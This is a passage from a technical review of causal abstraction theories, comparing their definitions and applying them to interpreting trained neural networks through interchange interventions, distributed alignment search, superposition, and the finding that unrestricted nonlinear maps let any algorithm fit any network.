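Beckers and Halpern's original definition is stricter than either, because it requires agreement in every context and so does not average over people.

### The order of strength

In Lorenz and Tull's versions, each of these relations implies the next:

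mechanism-level → constructive → strong → exact.

The outer two implications hold by definition. The middle one is a theorem, and its proof uses the fact that a downward abstraction yields an upward one.

None of the implications reverses. The example of two siblings with a shared gene is a constructive abstraction but not a mechanism-level one. With the half-and-half program, the T → D model is a strong abstraction but not a constructive one. Without the mixed settings, it is an exact transformation but not a strong abstraction, because do(T=1) is missing.

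Under the original definitions, proving that a strong abstraction is also an exact transformation involves showing that ω preserves the order of interventions, as Rubenstein and colleagues require. The ω that Beckers and Halpern derive from τ always preserves it. Suppose intervention j makes all the settings of i and some more. Fewer low-level states are compatible with j, and their images under τ are among the images of the states compatible with i. If both interventions have translations, ω(j) must therefore make every setting that ω(i) makes. Agreement in every context implies agreement between distributions, provided the high-level contexts have the distribution that τ_U gives them.

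Beckers and Halpern conjecture that strong abstractions are constructive, and they allow only do-interventions at the low level. The half-and-half program therefore does not settle their conjecture, which remains open.

Lorenz and Tull place *iso-constructive abstraction* between constructive and strong abstraction. It recodes the low-level variables with an invertible map and then applies a constructive abstraction. For example, one can recode x₁ and x₂ as their sum and difference, then treat the sum and the difference as separate clusters. Lorenz and Tull prove that every iso-constructive abstraction is strong, and they ask which strong abstractions are not iso-constructive. The cholesterol model with the half-and-half program is one such abstraction, but only because they define iso-constructive abstraction for deterministic models.

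Counterfactual abstraction does not fit into this single line, because it neither implies mechanism-level abstraction nor follows from it. The siblings' totals are not a mechanism-level abstraction, but they satisfy the counterfactual condition, because nobody intervenes on the gene and setting one sibling's levels leaves the other's total unchanged. The cholesterol model with equal effects and separate background factors is mechanism-level as a network but fails the counterfactual test. Counterfactual abstraction does imply constructive abstraction between the corresponding networks, since a do-query is a counterfactual query about a single world.

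### Comparisons without a general theorem

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* states that causal transformations and exact transformations coincide wherever both apply, but supports this only with the Gaussian example. The two can differ if the allowed interventions exclude the mixed settings. In that case, the T → D model is an exact transformation of the cholesterol model, but no causal transformation uses the same map. The two conditions agree if the allowed interventions include every setting of every union of clusters, τ is surjective and works cluster by cluster, and ω comes from τ.

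A similar partial translation connects causal spaces with the categorical definitions. If two networks are finite and acyclic, and the clusters cover all the low-level variables, a perfect abstraction between their causal spaces satisfies the same equations as a constructive abstraction between the networks.

The two can differ when the clusters leave a variable out, as in the constructive abstraction that omits Z, the variable through which W determines X and Y. A perfect abstraction has to put Z in a cluster, but no choice of cluster works if the maps leave W, X and Y unchanged. Putting Z with X or Y fails for the same reason as in the example of the gene that influences both smoking and cancer. Putting Z with W fails because an experimenter can set W to 0 and Z to 1, which makes X equal to 1 instead of 0.

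Neither Buchholz and colleagues nor Lorenz and Tull provide a general translation between causal spaces and the categorical definitions, and one would face obstacles in both directions. Causal spaces contain no mechanisms, so they have no counterpart to mechanism-level abstraction. Some causal spaces describe cycles or continuous time, for which the categorical definitions have no diagrams.

The categorical proposals are not all connected to one another either. Lorenz and Tull leave open how their functors relate to those of D'Acunto and colleagues, which represent a whole model by one arrow, and have yet to work out what violations of Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition mean in their framework. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* asked whether exact transformations fit a categorical definition. Within months, Lorenz and Tull gave an answer with their upward abstractions,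 which include exact transformations, though without the order condition.

### Restatements, new theorems and new distinctions

Calling the consistency square a natural transformation is a restatement, as is listing the queries that turn a general definition into a constructive abstraction or an exact transformation. Such restatements give a modeller no new information about two finite networks, but they can make a definition apply more widely. For instance, Lorenz and Tull's downward abstractions also apply to quantum circuits.

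The bound on accumulated errors is a new theorem about such networks. It also matters in practice, because it does not hold for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which a modeller might well choose.

The results on gluing are partly new. A non-categorical method for merging experts' compatible models already existed, but pushouts and pullbacks add a test of whether the given models determine the merged model or the modeller must make a further assumption.

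The uniqueness theorem for perfect abstractions comes from measure theory, but the same argument shows that in a constructive abstraction, the low-level model determines the answer to every high-level do-query. Lorenz and Tull note that the full set of do-interventions is enough to identify a causal model, so for finite networks the high-level model is unique except for arrows that have no effect.

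The new distinctions may matter more for practice than the theorems. Reporting "an abstraction" in the older vocabulary leaves open whether each high-level mechanism has its own low-level counterpart, and the siblings show that correct predictions do not settle this. The distinction between downward and upward abstraction separates a claim about every value of a variable from a claim about listed values. Englberger and Dhami add a distinction between grouping values by what they cause and grouping them by what causes them, although their definition of the second fails as written.

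### Does category theory only restate known results?

A sceptic of the categorical approach can point out that Rubenstein and colleagues proved in 2017, without category theory, that exact transformations compose. Their proof joins two consistency squares, as the categorical proofs do, and uses the fact that a composite of surjective, order-preserving maps is also surjective and order-preserving. Lorenz and Tull do not write out a proof that their abstractions compose, and remark only that this is straightforward to verify.

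The sceptic can also point out that the proof of the error bound needs only two elementary properties of a distance, and that the formalism has not prevented mistakes. Englberger and Dhami's main theorem, Otsuka and Saigo's random translations, and Mahadevan's account of interventions all needed correction.

The sceptic is right about composition of exact abstractions, but the 2017 result assumes that someone has already checked every square, and the categorical work reduces how many need checking. In the voting example, the high-level model has six variables open to intervention: the two advertisements, the three group totals and the outcome. Checking constructive abstraction directly means comparing the models for each of the 64 sets of these variables. Because the clusters are extra-simple, checking one square for each of the six mechanisms is enough, and the two for the advertisements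 are trivial. With n such variables, there are n squares to check instead of 2ⁿ. Induction along the graph could also prove that n squares are enough, so category theory is not indispensable, but diagrams make the result almost immediate and show which graphs it covers.

The 2017 result also does not cover inexact abstractions or maps that add variables, and composition can fail in both cases. The question of which maps form a category led directly to the discovery of these limits, although the proofs rely on ordinary probability theory.

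## What the added generality does for trained neural networks

A trained neural network is a completely known causal model. Its variables are the inputs, neuron activations and outputs, and its weights determine each mechanism. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) write the network as a chain of functions, each computing one layer's activations from the previous layer's. An experimenter can set any neuron to any value and compute the later layers as usual. The high-level model is an algorithm that the network may have learned.

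The τ-based definitions already cover this basic case. The more general ones could help when features are spread over many neurons, when outputs are random, or when an explanation has several levels. They could also help exclude explanations that fit a network only because the abstraction map is too flexible.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Suppose a network receives two pairs of objects and must output "yes" exactly when the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this task computes E₁, whether the first pair matches, and E₂, whether the second pair matches. It then outputs "yes" if E₁ and E₂ are equal.

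A researcher can test whether certain neurons hold E₁ with an *interchange intervention*. For example, the base input could be A, A, B, C, where E₁ is true and E₂ is false, and the source input could be D, E, F, F, where E₁ is false and E₂ is true. The correct answer to both is "no". The researcher runs the network on the source input, records the activations of those neurons, and inserts them into a run on the base input. If the neurons hold E₁, both E₁ and E₂ are now false, and the answer should change to "yes". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such tests in which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

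Lorenz and Tull define a matching relation, *interchange abstraction*, which uses the same consistency square as constructive abstraction but tests only activations that the network produces on some input. Different clusters can receive activations from different inputs, so the inserted combination may be one that no single input produces. The definition also includes the case with no intervention, so the network must agree with the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

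Interchange abstraction is weaker than constructive abstraction. Suppose two neurons copy the same input bit and the output is their sum. The high-level model has a single bit X and outputs 2X. On every input, the neurons are both 0 or both 1, so the output is 0 or 2, which matches 2X. Setting one neuron to 1 and the other to 0 gives an output of 1, which the high-level model never produces. The high-level model is therefore an interchange abstraction but not a constructive one, whatever value τ assigns to the mixed state.

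The weaker relation is enough to explain how the network processes its usual inputs, but someone who plans to edit activations directly needs a stronger one, because the edit may create a state that no test covered.

### Features spread over several neurons

Both relations give each high-level variable its own cluster of neurons, but a network may store a feature as a direction across many neurons. For example, suppose a network with inputs a and b has two hidden neurons, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, and outputs (h₁² − h₂²)/4, which equals ab. A natural high-level model multiplies two variables, but neither neuron holds a or b alone.

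A change of coordinates solves the problem. Let u = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and v = (h₁ − h₂)/2, which equal a and b. If a = 1 and b = 2, the neuron values are h₁ = 3 and h₂ = −1, and the output is 2. To set u to 5 without changing v, we convert u = 5 and v = 2 back to h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 3. The output is then (49 − 9)/4 = 10, which matches the high-level model's prediction of 5 × 2.

Lorenz and Tull turn this into a general construction, a *distributed abstraction*:

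1. Combine all the mechanisms into one function F, which takes the old values of all variables to their new values.
2. Choose an invertible map ρ from the old variables to new ones, and form ρ ∘ F ∘ ρ⁻¹.
3. Find out which new variables depend on which. If these dependencies form an acyclic graph, and ρ keeps inputs separate from other variables, the result is a causal model in the new coordinates.
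4. Apply an ordinary constructive or interchange abstraction to that model.

The third step can fail if ρ mixes neurons from different layers. Suppose neuron A copies an input i, and neuron B copies A. If ρ recodes them as p = A + B and q = A − B, the new value of p is i + (p + q)/2, so p depends on itself. This cannot happen if ρ recodes each layer separately, because every layer depends only on earlier ones.

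Setting u to 5 replaces the mechanisms of both original neurons with h₁ = 5 + b and h₂ = 5 − b. This is an intervention in Lorenz and Tull's wider sense, but not a do-intervention on the neurons, because both still depend on b.

Researchers were already using such interventions. *Distributed alignment search*, a method by Geiger and colleagues, uses a learned orthogonal matrix to rotate or reflect the activations so that interchange interventions in the new coordinates match the algorithm. Lorenz and Tull remark that earlier work did not derive the form of these interventions or define the abstraction they belong to. Their construction does both and makes the acyclicity condition explicit, but it does not provide a new way to find ρ.

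### More features than dimensions

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami represent this with functors that are looser than strict ones. A *strict* functor represents joint values as pairs. A *strong* functor requires only an invertible map between pairs and joint values, such as the one between (a, b) and (h₁, h₂) in the example above. A *lax* functor requires only a map from pairs to joint values, which can send different pairs to the same state.

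For example, let three features correspond to directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane:

e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), e₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Three features with strengths a, b and c produce the state ae₁ + be₂ + ce₃. The directions e₁, e₂ and e₃ sum to zero, so the state is the same when all three strengths are 1 as when they are all 0.

A simple way to read a feature from a state is to take the state's dot product with the feature's direction. If we move the state one unit along e₁, the first reading rises by 1 and the other two each fall by 0.5. The three readings always sum to zero, so no intervention can change only one of them. An invertible linear change of coordinates does not help, because the space remains two-dimensional and cannot have three independent coordinates.

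A nonlinear readout can help if the features are sparse. Suppose strengths are never negative and at least one of the three features is off on any given input. Then subtracting the smallest reading from all three and multiplying by 2/3 recovers the strengths. For example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 give readings of 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Subtracting −1.5 from each gives 3, 1.5 and 0, and multiplying by 2/3 gives 2, 1 and 0.

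Researchers use *sparse autoencoders* to look for such readouts in real networks. These encode activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once, and learn to reconstruct the activations from that list. Englberger and Dhami interpret this as a search for an abstraction from a network with a lax functor to a model with a strict one.

The interpretation omits the main difficulty. A strict model with three features allows an experimenter to turn on all three, but the plane has no separate state for this, so an exact abstraction has to exclude some interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues' list of allowed interventions can already exclude them. A lax functor shows that features overlap but does not determine which interventions to keep. The usual training objective for sparse autoencoders doesn't determine this either, because it rewards sparse reconstruction and does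 not test whether setting a feature has the predicted effect.

Englberger and Dhami also describe circuits, the parts of a network that perform a given task, as abstractions of the network that still have the right inputs and outputs. Their rule that a deleted node may have at most one child makes this description hard to apply literally, because each neuron in a fully connected network feeds every neuron in the next layer. If a circuit keeps two neurons in one layer as separate variables, the modeller cannot delete any neuron in the previous layer.

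### Where randomness enters

Running a network on an input is usually deterministic, so every kernel involved is an ordinary function, and stochastic matrices add nothing. They become useful when a language model samples its text, when a network adds noise to its activations, or when the high-level model predicts only probabilities.

A deterministic definition can apply to sampled text if we treat the random seed as an extra input. Whether the two models agree in every context, as Beckers and Halpern require, then depends on how the sampling program uses the seed, just as it depended on the background factors in the cholesterol example. A definition that compares kernels does not depend on this detail, which is usually irrelevant to what the network has learned.

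Interchange interventions also involve an intervention kernel. Many source inputs make E₁ true, so a researcher who draws one at random is choosing a random implementation of do(E₁ = true). When the high-level model is deterministic, averaging over sources cannot hide an error, because the average gives an outcome probability 1 only if every source leads to it. When the model is probabilistic, averaging can hide errors, as in the total cholesterol example, so researchers who use probabilistic explanations should report results for each source as well as the average.

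Causal spaces add less for trained neural networks. Their kernels are most useful when a system's equations are unknown, but a network's weights already determine the effect of intervening on any set of neurons.

### Errors over several levels

A researcher might explain a network in stages, for instance by first finding a detailed algorithm and then simplifying it. Rischel and Weichwald's bound on the error accumulated over these stages uses the intervention with the largest error. This is too strict for deterministic networks because, if interventions can set the input, a single input on which the network and the algorithm give different answers produces the maximum error of 1.

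For an average error, there is a simple alternative. Let L be the network, M the detailed algorithm and H the simpler one. Draw a low-level intervention i at random, and let ω₁ and ω₂ translate interventions from L to M and from M to H. Suppose each step has an error of 5%:

- with probability 0.05, τ₁(L(i)) differs from M(ω₁(i));
- with probability 0.05, τ₂(M(ω₁(i))) differs from H(ω₂(ω₁(i))).

If neither happens, we can substitute the first equation into the second and get

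τ₂(τ₁(L(i))) = H(ω₂(ω₁(i))).

The two-step abstraction can therefore fail only when at least one of the steps fails. The probability of this is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, even if the two failures are correlated.

To use the bound, a researcher has to measure the second error on the interventions ω₁(i), in the proportions in which the first step produces them. Suppose M has 20 interventions and H is wrong about one of them. Testing all 20 equally often gives an error of 5%. But if half of the low-level interventions translate into the one that H gets wrong, the second error is 50%, and adding the first step's 5% error raises the bound to 55%. If the first step produces no intervention more than four times as often as the test did, the second error is at most 4 × 5% = 20% and the total at most 25%.

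This argument needs only elementary probability, although composing the two squares is what makes clear which distribution the second test has to use.

### When any algorithm fits any network

Distributed alignment search allows only linear changes of coordinates, but the definition of a distributed abstraction allows any invertible map. Sutter and colleagues prove that this makes it almost empty. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a distributed abstraction of every network that solves the task, as long as one tests only activations that arise from inputs or from earlier interchange interventions. The assumptions are that:

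- the possible inputs form a finite or countable set, as texts and digital images do;
- no layer loses information about the input;
- from every layer, some activations lead to each possible answer;
- the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, transformers (the networks behind current language models) satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 when their weights are random.

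The proof constructs the coordinates. For example, the matching task with four bits as objects has 16 inputs, which we can number from 1 to 16. For a network with three hidden neurons, we choose three new coordinates, each of which contains the number of the current input. We use one coordinate for E₁ and another for E₂, and leave the third unused. Each coordinate identifies the input, so we can compute the correct value of E₁ or E₂ from it.

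An interchange intervention can take the three coordinates from three different inputs. This gives 16³ = 4,096 combinations, of which only 16 occur without interventions. The other 4,080 do not yet correspond to any activations, so we can assign each one to unused activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. The intervention then always appears to work, because the map back to the neurons is a lookup table of those answers.

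Such a map might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They trained small three-layer networks on the matching task, using vectors of four numbers as objects, and compared maps based on individual neurons, orthogonal matrices, and invertible neural networks. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithm with E₁ and E₂ fell substantially in the third layer, as in earlier work. With nonlinear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the choice of map. Even in networks with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy.

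However, for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer, accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, including the nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their invertible networks, since the hidden layers seem to contain the first object.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all sizes, with 100% accuracy for models with random weights.

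These models do not solve the task, so the theorem does not cover them. Using the same input as both source and base would reveal the failure, because the interchange intervention then changes nothing, whatever the coordinates, and the model gives its own wrong answer. A model that fails the task can therefore score 100% only if the tests leave out such cases. Interchange abstraction excludes these models because it requires agreement without interventions, but so do the τ-based definitions that Sutter and colleagues use.

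### Would a stricter definition help?

For networks that do solve the task, requiring mechanism-level abstraction in the new coordinates would rule out the map in the proof. E₁ should depend only on the first two objects, but its coordinate contains the number of the whole input and so depends on all four. The clusters are therefore not simple, and mechanism-level abstraction requires simple clusters even when all mechanisms are deterministic.

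A slightly different map passes the test, at least for a network with one hidden layer. Its E₁ coordinate records only whether the first pair matches, its E₂ coordinate does the same for the second pair, and its third coordinate contains the number of the input. These coordinates have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, of which 16 occur without interventions. We assign the other 48 to unused activations from which the network outputs "yes" exactly when E₁ and E₂ are equal. Each coordinate then depends only on the right inputs, and the output depends only on E₁ and E₂. The recoded network therefore matches the algorithm mechanism by mechanism, whatever its weights compute.

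Testing all values of the coordinates does not help either. Let a positive number in the coordinate for E₁ or E₂ mean "true" and any other number "false". For each answer, uncountably many activations lead to it and uncountably many coordinate values should lead to it, even without the 64 combinations above. One can therefore pair the remaining activations with the remaining coordinate values so that the algorithm's prediction holds for every do-intervention on the new coordinates.

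By a standard theorem in measure theory, this pairing can be made measurable in both directions, so a definition that requires only measurable maps cannot exclude it. Perfect abstractions between causal spaces assign whole neurons to clusters, which excludes changes of coordinates, including the harmless example with u and v. The objection disappears if the modeller recodes the network first. Arbitrary measurable maps can even make the three features in a plane independent, because a measurable one-to-one correspondence exists between a plane and three-dimensional space.

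Requiring the maps to be smooth is not enough when the set of tests is finite. In two or more dimensions, a smooth invertible map can move any finite list of points, such as the 4,096 combinations in the proof, to any other list of the same length.

The choice of category could in principle restrict the maps. For example, the only invertible arrows in Fritz's category of Gaussian kernels are linear maps, possibly with a shift. But that category excludes a neural network's nonlinear mechanisms, so a modeller needs one category for the network and a separate, smaller class of permitted coordinate changes. Sutter and colleagues already define abstraction relative to such a class, without category theory.

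### Choosing which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps when there is reason to believe that a network stores the relevant features linearly. Their results for the largest Pythia model give this some support. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, and the linear map's accuracy rose as the model improved. An eight-layer invertible network was nearly perfect from the start, so its accuracy could not show what the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they can also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their preference for the linear result.

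Otherwise, one has to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with *probes*, small models trained to predict a feature from a network's activations. A complex probe may learn to compute the feature itself instead of finding it in the network. Proposed remedies included measuring how well a probe can memorize arbitrary labels and how much information is needed to describe it, but none settled the debate. In the Pythia experiment, invertible networks with only one or two layers reached perfect accuracy later in training. Finding the simplest map that works may therefore be more informative than measuring the accuracy of a powerful one.

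Testing on new inputs is another safeguard, since a lookup table has no entries for them. The learned maps worked on test sentences that were not in the training data, but accuracy was low when those sentences used names that did not appear in training. A researcher who claims that a network contains a general algorithm should therefore test it on new names or objects, not only on new combinations of old ones.

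D'Acunto and colleagues also restrict the maps to matrices that satisfy VᵀV = 1, but their general semantic embedding principle would allow a lookup table too. Their experiments used synthetic and brain data, not trained networks. Neither Lorenz and Tull nor Englberger and Dhami report experiments on trained networks. Nothing in these categorical works identifies a feature of a trained network that τ-based methods had missed, and the experiments that revealed the problem with unrestricted maps used τ-based definitions.
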